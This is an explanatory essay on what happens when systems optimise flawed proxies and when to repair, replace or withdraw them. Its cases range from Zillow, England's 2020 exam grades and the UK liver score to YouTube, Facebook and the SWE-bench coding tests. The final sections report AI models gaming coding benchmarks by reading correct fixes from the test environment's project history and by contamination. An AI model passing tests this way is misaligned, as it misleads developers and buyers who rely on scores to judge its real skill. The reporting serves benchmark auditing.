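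Checking such a forecast against police records can't reveal the fault. One way to find it is to send a few patrols to districts chosen at random and compare the number of offences each patrol finds. Another is to survey residents about crimes they have suffered, since their answers don't depend on where the police were. If either method shows the districts to be equal, the patrols created the difference in the records.

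A milder version of this worry applies to the new sepsis model. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if a doctor orders a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders and so help make its own prediction come true. Wong and colleagues raised this possibility because staff in their study could see the alerts. Recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which is reassuring but only indirect evidence, because the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old model. The studies at Mass General Brigham and near Boston avoided the problem by running the model without showing doctors its scores. Their per-patient AUCs under Sepsis-3, 0.89 and 0.86, were within the range that Wong and colleagues had found, so the alerts' influence on doctors probably doesn't explain most of the new model's improvement.

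## Deciding whether to repair, replace or withdraw

Suppose the help desk's managers have phoned their customers, confirmed the autumn decline and traced it to the tuning. They can now repair the assistant, give it a new measure to optimise or withdraw it. To choose, they need to answer four questions in order. Is the assistant worse than having none? Could the company get a better measure, and what would that take? Can customers safely keep using the assistant during the repair? Who has the authority to stop the assistant? The order matters because a team that starts with the second question may spend three months designing a new measure while the old one continues to do damage.

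### Two kinds of loss

Neth makes the first two questions precise with two definitions, both of which use the final state that a search reaches when it has fully optimised the proxy. *Actual proxy loss* is the goal's value in the starting state minus its value in the final state. *Ideal proxy loss* is the goal's value in the best feasible state minus its value in the final state.

In Neth's two-feature example, the goal is x + y and the proxy is x. The final state is worth about 4.25 and the best feasible state about 6.64, so the ideal loss is about 2.40 wherever the search begins. The actual loss depends on the starting state. If the search starts from (3, 3), which is worth 6, the actual loss is 1.75, so the company would have done better to stay at the starting state. If it starts from (2, 2), which is worth 4, the actual loss is −0.25, a small gain.

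A positive actual loss is a reason to return to the starting state, while a negative one is a reason to keep the system running until something better is ready. The ideal loss is the most that a better measure can be worth. Neth points out that optimising the true goal beats optimising the proxy as long as the extra cost is no more than the ideal loss.

That comparison leaves out the option of going back, which can change the answer. Suppose measuring and optimising the true goal takes 1 unit of resources.

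| Option | Value from (3, 3) | Value from (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave things as they were | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| Optimise the proxy fully | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Pay 1 to optimise the true goal | 5.64 | 5.64 |

From (2, 2), the company should pay for the better measure. From (3, 3), paying for it is better than optimising the proxy, but going back is better than either, and a perfect measure is worth buying only if it costs less than 0.64. A company that doesn't first consider going back could therefore pay far too much.

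Both definitions also assume that the search has finished. If it had stopped at (3.58, 3), where the goal peaks, the same subtractions would give an ideal loss of 0.06 and an actual loss of −0.58. Managers should therefore judge the system as it is now, and the easiest repair may be to go back to an earlier copy.

In practice, companies rarely know either the ideal loss or the actual loss. Calculating the ideal loss requires the best attainable result, which a company seldom knows, but a trial can sometimes establish a minimum. If using another criterion produces 50 more working products per 1,000 tickets, the ideal loss is at least 50 per 1,000. The actual loss is easier to estimate, provided the company kept a comparison group or good earlier records.

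The help desk has such records. In spring, about 824 of every 1,000 customers ended up with a working product, including those helped by staff. In autumn, the assistant closed 900 of 1,000 tickets, but only 540 of those customers ended up with a working product. Even if staff fixed all of the other 100 problems, the total would be 640, so the loss is at least 184 working products per 1,000 tickets.

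But the company may be unable to return to its starting state. Suppose it has deleted the spring version and laid off most of its agents, and the remaining staff can answer only 400 of every 1,000 tickets. At the spring success rate, they would fix about 330 problems. Switching off the autumn assistant tomorrow, bad as it is, would leave even more customers without a working product.

### Running a faulty system during the repair

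If the repair takes six weeks and the desk receives 1,000 tickets a week, leaving the autumn version in place will mean at least 1,100 fewer working products than with the spring version. If the spring version still exists, the company should restore it before working on the repair, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

If there is no old version to restore, the managers can narrow what the assistant does. It might keep the easy tickets and pass the hard ones to staff, with a button that lets any customer reach a person. This is acceptable if people can undo the remaining mistakes and will notice them in time. For example, a customer can reopen a wrongly closed ticket but can't recover a wiped disk. The managers should also set a written date for withdrawing the assistant if the repair isn't finished, because a temporary arrangement can easily last for years.

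### Who stops a system, and why

In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence on how organisations make this decision. They define abandonment as a decision to stop developing or using an algorithm because of its actual or potential harms. They searched research articles and three databases of AI incidents, consulted experts, and chose 40 cases from different fields, each with enough public documents to build a timeline. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the systems and were still using the rest.

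Johnson and colleagues sort the events into six phases, which can repeat or occur out of order. In *discovery*, people learn that an algorithm exists or does harm. In *diagnosis*, critics gather evidence, and in *dissemination* they publicise it. In *dialogue*, they argue with the owner, who then makes a *decision* to repair the system, abandon it or change nothing. The last phase, *death*, covers what happens after the owner abandons the system.

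The speed of withdrawal varied widely. Pittsburgh tried out predictive policing for more than a year before the public heard about it. Oregon had been piloting a tool that predicted child maltreatment for four years when the Associated Press published a critical story, and within two weeks the state decided to stop using it. Consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that officials used on people who might not know about them. Stand-alone products such as chatbots were also easier to drop than algorithms that other procedures depended on.

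Arkansas shows the harm such dependence can do. The state used an algorithm to set how many hours of home care disabled people received, and it cut many people's hours sharply. One of them wrote to ask the state to turn the algorithm off and go back to human assessment. Nobody at the state could explain the cuts, but it took three years and a court ruling to end the system. When courts struck down algorithms like this one, officials scrambled to set up another process, such as training human assessors. Johnson and colleagues recommend planning and budgeting for a back-up before anyone needs it.

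Most of the abandonments were the owner's choice. Few owners explained their decision publicly, but those who did usually cited harm. Courts and regulators could overrule an unwilling owner, though this was slow and expensive. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose care an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts to reach a settlement.

Many owners tried a repair first. Johnson and colleagues count Epic's second sepsis model as a repair. Repairs don't help when critics object to the goal itself. For example, if a landlord made a facial recognition system equally accurate for every tenant, tenants who don't want their landlord to track them would still object.

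Stopping a system often leaves its past decisions in force. In most cases, owners did not reconsider them, so job applicants whom an algorithm had rejected stayed rejected. A city may also have the authority to stop only its own use of a system. Palo Alto dropped the policing software PredPol, but the company that made it still had contracts with dozens of other US cities. One month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, the company changed its name to Geolitica.

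In research for Carnegie UK's *Automating Public Services* (2022), the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University studied automated systems that governments had cancelled. Its researchers identified 61 in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States, according to their summary in the University of Southampton's *Governments’ use of automated decision-making systems reflects systemic issues of injustice*. They looked most closely at fraud detection, child welfare and policing. Whittaker and Taylor, of the law firm Burges Salmon, relay the researchers' broad reasons for the cancellations: systems missed their goals, did serious harm, or met opposition from communities, journalists or lawyers. The researchers had told The MJ, a local-government magazine, that these reasons overlapped and that some agencies found their systems less useful than expected.

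Neither study can show how often organisations withdraw failing systems, because both depend on cases that became public and would probably miss a firm that quietly switched off an unprofitable model. Johnson and colleagues also preferred well-documented cases, which may make press coverage look more important than it is, because a system that nobody wrote about could hardly enter the sample. They counted PredPol as abandoned because at least one police force had dropped it, so 24 out of 40 is not a withdrawal rate. They suspect that some owners had unpublished reasons, such as pressure from shareholders or poor financial forecasts.

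### Zillow's home-buying programme

Zillow's withdrawal from home buying is one commercial withdrawal that became public. The US property website began buying homes in 2018. It made owners a cash offer, carried out light repairs and resold the homes, hoping for a small margin on each. It couldn't know its profit until it resold a home, so it based its offers on a forecast of the resale price.

A company can lose money using a forecast like this even if the forecast is right on average, because sellers choose which offers to accept. Suppose the forecast is $20,000 too high for half of all homes and $20,000 too low for the other half. If owners know their homes well and accept only generous offers, the company overpays for every home it buys. Testing the forecast on all the homes in a city would not reveal the problem, so the company would have to check it on the homes it had bought.

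Zillow's failure was visible in its accounts. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the programme and cut about a quarter of its staff. It also wrote down the value of the homes it owned by $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back. Zillow blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices, and it is unclear how much the sellers' choices contributed.

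Zillow's case was relatively easy to decide. The loss was in dollars, the company could stop buying homes, and its managers controlled both the forecast and the home-buying programme. Nothing replaced the programme at first, although Zillow later agreed to send interested sellers to a rival, Opendoor. Opendoor kept buying homes and lost more than $1 billion in 2022, when the US housing market cooled. Zillow therefore probably did better by leaving, though its results might have differed from Opendoor's. It still publishes automated valuations but no longer buys homes based on them.

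### England's exam grades in 2020

In 2020 the government cancelled A-level exams, which universities in England use to choose students, because of the pandemic. The goal was to give each student the grade they would have earned. Ofqual, the exam regulator, had schools submit a predicted grade for each student and a ranking of the students in each subject. For larger classes, its model used the ranking but not the predicted grades. It calculated how many of each grade the class should get from the school's recent results, adjusted for the current students' earlier attainment, then assigned the grades in rank order.

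The measure of a student's ability therefore depended partly on other students' results. Suppose a school has had no A in chemistry for three years, and this year's class is no stronger on paper. The model would give the class few or no As, so its best student would probably get a B even if she deserved better. Students in very small classes received the grades their teachers had predicted, because the model had too little data on those classes. This favoured private schools, where small classes are more common.

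The national totals looked fine because Ofqual had designed the model to keep them close to those of earlier years. The failure showed on results day, 13 August, when nearly 40% of A-level grades came out lower than teachers had predicted. Students protested, and four days later the government dropped the model. Students received their teachers' grades, or the model's where those were higher.

The government could act this fast because it already had the teachers' grades. It was also under pressure to do so, because universities were about to fill their places. Johnson and colleagues cite the exams as one of the few cases in which an owner reversed an algorithm's past decisions in bulk.

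The replacement did better for strong students at schools with weak records, but the share of grades at A or A* rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%, far more than students could plausibly have improved in a year. This made the grades harder to compare with those of other years, and popular universities had to find room for many more students who had met the conditions of their offers. Nobody could tell which set of grades was more accurate for individual students, because most of them never sat the exams.

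### The UK liver-offering score

Donated livers are scarce, so any way of allocating them disadvantages some patients. About 700 people in the UK are waiting for a transplant, and 69 died waiting in one year, according to the BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. In 2018 the health service replaced regional offering with a national scheme. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the scheme's aims as gaining more life-years from donated livers and reducing deaths on the waiting list.

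The British Liver Trust, a charity, distinguishes three principles for allocating donated livers. A scheme could favour the patients in most danger (need), those who would live longest after surgery (utility), or those who would gain the most from a transplant (benefit). The UK scheme uses benefit. For each donated liver, it estimates how long each patient would survive with that liver and how long without a transplant, then offers it to the patient with the largest difference.

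These estimates cover only the next five years. Suppose a 30-year-old would live for 3.8 of those years without a transplant and 4.7 with one, while a 65-year-old would live for 2.0 and 4.3. The score is 0.9 years for the younger patient and 2.3 for the older one, who gets the liver. Over a lifetime, the younger patient might have gained thirty years and the older one twelve. A longer horizon would come closer to the stated aim of gaining life-years, but the forecasts would be much less certain, because doctors know how patients fare after thirty years only from operations carried out at least thirty years ago.

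The scheme started well by its own aims. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* reports that in the first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell, survival after joining the list improved, and survival after surgery got no worse. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in care may have helped. Livers also shifted from younger to older patients, and death rates became more equal across age groups.

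Longer waits for younger patients were the first sign of trouble. Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people* reports that before the change, patients aged 26 to 39 waited about 40 days longer than those over 60. The gap later grew to 156 days. NHS Blood and Transplant told the BBC that it had to make difficult decisions and that the system was saving lives. The longer waits don't prove that the score was faulty, because any scheme that puts the most endangered patients first will make the others wait.

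Narayanan, Wang and colleagues make a more serious criticism in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* They argue that some younger patients seemed unable to get a liver however ill they became. If so, the score was failing to respond even when these patients were in urgent danger. Attia, Rowe and other specialists raised further doubts in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*. Patient charities asked for a peer review of the score because they couldn't tell how much weight each factor had, according to PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025).

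In Neth's terms, the actual loss for the waiting list as a whole appears to be negative, so going back to the old regional scheme might lead to more deaths. For younger patients alone, it may well be positive. To add the two together, someone has to decide how to weigh a young person's lost decades against an older person's lost years, and data cannot settle that. The case for repair was therefore stronger than the case for withdrawal, but the repair was slow. NHS Blood and Transplant kept the same criterion but updated the score's estimates in October 2022, four years after launch, and in May 2023 set one factor, whether the patient was already in hospital, to zero.

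In *NLOS*, PSC Support complains that other agreed adjustments had waited more than five years. The charity represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile-duct disease often diagnosed in young adults. During the wait, some of these patients got livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, for which transplant centres still choose the recipients. PSC Support calls this a lifeline because doctors can help patients whom the score serves poorly, and it wants centres to keep choosing until there is evidence that the new scheme works.

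The health service can also suspend the score's choices at short notice. It did so from March to July 2020 because of the pandemic, letting centres consider any of their patients for a liver that the scheme had offered to a named patient. In ordinary times, however, a suspension would bring back any inequalities that arise when each centre chooses for itself.

A review has since recommended replacing the criterion. As PSC Support describes the draft, the new score would be based on need, include quality of life and more clinical factors, and not use unadjusted age. Patients could appeal against their priority. The review acknowledges that doctors have no validated tool for measuring quality of life in this setting, so part of the proposed score doesn't exist yet.

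Manas (2025) told transplant staff in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished by December 2025 and the work was moving to implementation under Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe, one of the specialists who had written to *The Lancet*. The new scheme had no results yet to compare with the old one's. It could shorten young patients' waits and still reduce total survival, if more livers go to people who are too ill to live long after surgery. To find out, the health service will have to count deaths before and after transplants, separately for each age group.

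## Replacing the criterion: feeds, videos and coding tests

The new liver-offering score has no results yet, but YouTube, Facebook and the developers of coding tests replaced their criteria years ago, and each has done so more than once. Company statements, leaked memos and outside experiments show part of what happened afterwards.

### YouTube replaces clicks with minutes

YouTube recommends videos on each viewer's homepage and in an "Up Next" list beside the video they are watching. These recommendations drive around 70% of all views, according to Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*, so people who make videos for a living have a strong reason to learn what gets a video recommended.

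Until 2012 YouTube designed these features to drive views, and a view began with a click. Clicks were a reasonable first choice because people rarely click on a video they don't want to watch, but they have to click before they know what is in it. In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), YouTube describes a viewer who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match, clicks on a promising title and finds a fan talking in a bedroom, then tries the next video and finds another fan. Each disappointing click counted as a success, much as bad results had raised the number of queries at Bing. Some uploaders exploited this with sexual thumbnails, as YouTube acknowledged in *Why We Focus on Watch Time*.

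YouTube switched its suggested videos to the new measure, *watch time*, in March 2012 and its search results in October. It summed up the early results as "less clicking, more watching". Suppose 100 people see the thumbnail of each of two videos. Sixty click on the first and watch for 30 seconds each, a total of 30 minutes. Twenty click on the second and watch for six minutes each, a total of 120 minutes. The first video gets three times as many clicks but only a quarter of the watch time.

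Views fell by 20% immediately. YouTube said that total watch time rose at once and kept rising, but Softpedia reported that total time on the site had fallen, even though the average view had lengthened from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. That is a rise of 17%, and with 20% fewer views, each view would have to last 25% longer to keep the total level. The two accounts may cover different periods, so this doesn't prove YouTube wrong. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* reports YouTube's later claim that watch time had grown by 50% a year since 2012. Even if that is right, growth in watch time isn't evidence that watch time is a good criterion.

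Some video makers immediately shortened their videos so that more viewers would reach the end, and others lengthened them to collect more minutes. YouTube told them that neither trick would work, because it was optimising the length of the whole viewing session, including whatever people watched next. This measure made the simplest tricks less effective, but it also rewarded videos for keeping people on YouTube.

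### Adding satisfaction to watch time

People sometimes regret the time they spend watching. In 2021, YouTube gave the example of someone who stays up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. So YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only four- and five-star viewing as *valued watchtime*. If people watch a video for ten minutes on average and 30% of them rate it highly, it gets about three valued minutes per viewer, while a five-minute video that 80% rate highly gets about four.

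Most viewers never fill in a survey, so YouTube trained a reward model for videos, which predicts how each viewer would have answered. The company checks the predictions against survey answers held back from the training data. This check can show whether the model predicts the answers of people who respond to surveys, but it can't show what other viewers think, or whether someone who gave a video five stars at midnight would still give it five stars a week later.

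Satisfaction is also an imperfect measure because viewers may be very satisfied with misleading videos. YouTube gives the example of videos claiming that the Earth is flat. It therefore pays people to judge whether videos are misleading or harmful, trains a model on those judgements, and demotes whatever the model classes as "borderline". After YouTube began doing this in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching borderline videos that it had recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. Demoting a category of video will almost inevitably reduce viewing of it, so the figure is little help in assessing the harmful videos that the model fails to recognise.

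An earlier change is more informative. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with having no limits on them. The ranking was meant to increase watch time, but it had apparently been promoting videos that reduced it.

Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineer, said in Tubefilter (2021) that satisfaction was the most important thing for the recommendation system after responsibility. But YouTube did not drop the older measures. A YouTube guide still lists click-through rate and average viewing time alongside surveys and likes, and Search Engine Journal reported in 2025 that both older measures remained important. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, cites a 2019 paper in which Google engineers describe balancing engagement against satisfaction. Outsiders can't tell how much weight YouTube now gives each.

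Researchers can test how a recommendation system responds to complaints. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) describes an audit in which automated accounts first watched videos on an unwanted topic and then tried to get rid of it. Neither step had much effect on the recommendations shown beside a video. In the paper's survey of 300 American users, 44% didn't know that the "Not interested" button existed. Those who did know rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5 on average. In Mozilla's research, people described watching "guilty pleasures" and clickbait that they didn't want to see again, and Mozilla argued that their explicit feedback should count for more.

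The outside evidence is more favourable to YouTube on another criticism, that its recommendations pull people towards extreme politics. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies in which users often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

### Facebook's points for "meaningful" interactions

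In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg changed the goal he set Facebook's product managers from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He said that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for people's well-being than contact with others, and he expected time on Facebook to fall. Facebook also had a commercial motive. Internal documents obtained by the Wall Street Journal show that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that staff feared people would eventually leave. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the point system Facebook used to measure success.

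| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. It called the total *meaningful social interactions*, or MSI, and arranged each user's News Feed to maximise it.

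Facebook had surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, according to KEYT, a US broadcaster. People cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction. But a survey like this can cover only the comments and shares people already receive, so it can't predict what publishers and politicians will post after they learn that a comment counts as much as thirty likes.

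Suppose a cousin's wedding photo gets 100 likes, ten "love" reactions and four long comments, and a political insult gets 20 likes, 20 "angry" reactions and 20 long comments. Without the multipliers, the photo scores 270 (100 + 50 + 120) and the insult scores 720 (20 + 100 + 600). A long comment earns 30 points whether it is congratulatory or abusive.

By Facebook's own measures, the change worked. Time on the platform fell as predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and in tests that August the number of people using Facebook each day mostly rose. Users also found posts from close contacts more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, and many felt their feeds had got worse.

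Other evidence came from outside Facebook. Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, told the company that his most divisive material was going viral while posts about self-care and animals struggled. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. A 2019 report by the analytics firm NewsWhip found that the new ranking had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns, according to Nieman Lab (2021).

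Peretti and the parties had reasons to blame Facebook, and their reports have no comparison group. One research firm found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before the new ranking. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a fair reply to the claim that the ranking change caused polarisation in general, but not to the narrower finding by Facebook's own staff that publishers and parties were turning towards outrage because it earned points.

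### Changing the weights

Facebook's data scientists traced much of the problem to reshares. The ranking boosted posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares, and false and toxic posts were unusually common in those chains. In spring 2020 Facebook reduced this boost for civic and health information, after early tests showed that this helped limit false content.

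Anna Stepanov, who led one of the teams working on such repairs, proposed extending the change. After meeting Zuckerberg, she wrote that he was open to testing it, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook was now using MSI to decide what to launch as well as how to rank posts. Any repair that made people argue less would probably lower MSI, so using it to decide launches made its faults harder to correct. In August 2021 Facebook said that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to likely comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that for sensitive subjects the disadvantages of engagement measures outweighed the benefits.

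The emoji weights changed sooner. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, reconstruct their history from internal documents.

| Date | "Angry", in likes | "Love" and "sad", in likes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first change | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Facebook first gave all reactions a high weight because a reaction takes slightly more effort than a like, and because it wanted people to use the new buttons. One employee warned early on that this could let in spam and clickbait. In 2019 data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Staff twice proposed lowering the weight that year and were turned down. Meanwhile, Zuckerberg had publicly encouraged a user to click "angry" to show dislike of a post, which would have led Facebook to show that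 user more posts like it.

People clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times. At five points each, angry reactions added about 3% as many points as likes did. The weight had little effect on an average post but a large effect on the few posts that made people furious.

When Facebook finally set the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before. Merrill and Oremus give no sizes for these effects, and Facebook adjusted other signals around the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from this weight. Dani Lever, a company spokeswoman, said Facebook continued to study which content creates negative experiences in order to reduce that content's spread.

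The change also left most of the formula unchanged. If comments were still worth 30, the new weights would reduce the insult's score in the example above to 620 and the photo's to 240, so the insult would still rank far higher. Facebook did stop counting single-character comments, so a comment of "." was no longer worth 15 likes.

Another fault was how Facebook combined penalties with rewards. An average post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts had reached a billion. Facebook could halve the score of a post it judged harmful, but half a billion points was still enough to reach the top of the feed. This is the heavy-tailed problem that Kwa and colleagues described in reward models, and a cap on the score would have limited it whatever the weights were.

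### Testing other ways to rank a feed

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues measured what Twitter users would have seen under a different criterion, which the Facebook documents can't show. They recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of ten posts for each. Twitter's engagement-based ranking had chosen the first set, partly by predicting whether the user would reply, repost or linger. The second set was the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Participants then judged all the posts, mixed together in random order.

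The table gives the differences in standard deviations. If anger followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that the average post in the engagement feed was angrier than about 68% of posts in the chronological one.

| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in political posts | +0.75 |
| Anger expressed in all posts | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
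| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of those opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

In Twitter's own experiments, engagement ranking had increased the time people spent on the platform. So for political posts, time spent conflicts with what users say they want. For posts in general the two roughly agree, so the evidence doesn't show that engagement ranking generally gives people things they dislike.

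Milli and colleagues then replaced engagement with a score of +1, 0 or −1 for each of the roughly twenty posts, depending on whether the user wanted to see more like it, and kept the ten best. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, and its users were happier. But almost all the reduction in partisanship came from removing posts by the user's political opponents. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, the feed became much less hostile without showing users more of their own side.

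This part of the study was exploratory and used a pool of only twenty posts, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement. A platform choosing from thousands might find polite posts from the other side that people are glad to read. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole, and each saw only a snapshot. Milli and colleagues note that experiments on Facebook and Instagram lasting up to three months found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between political camps. But those experiments changed only individual users' feeds, so they could not measure changes in what everyone posts, which was the main complaint about MSI.

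A later experiment compared three rankings over two months and about 20 million posts, and surveyed participants weekly. One ranking imitated the engagement-based feeds of X and Meta, and one was chronological. The third pushed down "super-posters" and posts likely to be toxic, and raised posts likely to lead to constructive dialogue. Northwestern University (2026) reports that the third ranking reduced exposure to toxic posts while users enjoyed the platform about as much. The reduced exposure follows almost directly from the design. The finding about enjoyment is more useful because it suggests that platforms can show users less toxic content without making them unhappy.

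However, a feed that users enjoy more doesn't necessarily earn more revenue. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) describes a study that used a browser extension to estimate how toxic content affects engagement and users' welfare. As its title indicates, toxic content raised engagement. This conflicts with Facebook's finding that giving anger zero weight didn't reduce activity, and with the small rise in watch time after YouTube demoted tabloid videos. The three cases involved different content and products, so a platform would have to run its own test to learn how much revenue a cleaner feed would cost.

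### From SWE-bench to SWE-bench Verified

Software companies use scores on coding tests to decide which AI model to buy, and developers use them to decide whether a new model is ready. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores were a routine part of choosing a model. The best-known series of tests began in 2023 with *SWE-bench*, a set of 2,294 problems from 12 open-source projects. Django, a web framework, supplied 850 of them (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*).

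Each problem is a real bug report or feature request that programmers have already resolved. The model gets the request and the old code, and writes a change. The change must pass two sets of hidden tests, one that failed before the programmers made their own change and one that checks that everything else still works. The criterion is the share of problems solved.

The first version of SWE-bench gave scores that were too low. Some tests rejected correct repairs, some requests were too vague to follow, and some tests failed because of the computer they ran on. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers checking each one. In August 2024 it released *SWE-bench Verified*, a set of 500 problems that had passed the review. This quickly became the standard benchmark for companies to cite when launching models.

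By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct answer need not contain, such as a function name that the request never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

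The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems, although The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* applied it to the whole set. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the 500. If they were all impossible and the rest were sound, a model could score at most 83.6% by skill alone, which is close to what the leading models already scored.

Some models nevertheless solved problems that should have been nearly impossible, including 31 solved by GPT‑5.2. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that was not in the request, and the model's written reasoning referred to the version of Django that had introduced it. This is *contamination*, which means a model has seen test material during training. OpenAI had another model question GPT‑5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce some original repairs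 or exact wording from the requests. This shows that the models had seen some of the test, but not how many points they gained from it.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The Decoder saw a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated test can inflate rival models' scores. OpenAI also found contamination in its own model, and it published examples of the faulty tests that anyone can inspect.

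### From SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI had built *SWE-bench Pro* partly to deal with contamination. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 problems, some of which could take a professional hours or days, drawn from 41 projects. Eighteen of the projects are private and belong to start-ups. For the public ones, Scale chose code under licences that require anyone who builds on it to share their own code, hoping that AI companies would leave it out of their training data (Scale Labs, *SWE-Bench Pro*). People also rewrote the requests and checked the tests. The best model solved 23.3% of the problems at first, while leading models were scoring above 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

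Within eight months the top score on the 731 public problems had reached 80.3%. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after auditing those problems. Five engineers reviewed each problem that looked suspicious, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public set was broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives two counts of broken problems, 200 and 249, or 27% and 34% of the set. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent programmer's audit of the whole set, which found that 15% to 24% of the problems were unsolvable.

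If nobody could pass a broken problem by skill, and 30% were broken, the top score should not have exceeded about 70%. Either some of the broken problems could be solved after all, or models were passing them in some other way. Models could pass without solving a problem because the test environment included the project's full history, which contained the correct repair. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve, which makes a rival test called DeepSWE, reviewed sample runs and found that two Claude models had passed by reading the answer in more than 12% of them. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit that tracks scores on Pro, patched its copy of the environment but warned in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that its fixes might be incomplete.

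The word "broken" can therefore cover several faults with different remedies.

| Fault | Effect on the score | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model saw the answer during training | Too high | New or private problems |
| The tests reject correct answers | Too low, unless the model remembers the expected answer | Better tests |
| The model finds the answer in the test environment | Too high | Remove the answer |
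| Developers tune models to this kind of problem | Higher than general skill would justify | Judge the model on different work |

Of the four problems, only the last two, looking up the answer and tuning to the score, involve optimisation pressure on the score. A model rewarded for passing tests may learn to look up the answer, whereas a badly written test was faulty before anyone optimised for it. Tuning to the score is the hardest of the four to detect, because it involves no leak and breaks no rules. A developer may train on thousands of similar bug reports and release the version that scores best. Picking the top scorer from many versions also raises the score slightly through luck.

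None of the audits measured how much of the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% came from tuning. Scale's private problems could help estimate this, since a developer can't train on them directly. If a model improved far more on the public problems than on private ones of the same difficulty, the likely reason would be leaks or close tuning. Similar improvement on both would suggest real progress on this kind of work, and models did improve a great deal over those months.

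### What developers use now

OpenAI did not name a successor to Pro. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Indexの方法論* describes a ranking based on an equally weighted average of three tests: DeepSWE; Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a command-line terminal; and SWE-Atlas-QnA, which tests answering questions about a codebase. Artificial Analysis had dropped Pro before OpenAI's audit, after finding that some models copied answers from the project histories. An average is harder to raise with one trick, but a developer can still tune to all three tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the older test "Flawed", and Epoch AI runs it on 484 problems that work on its machines.

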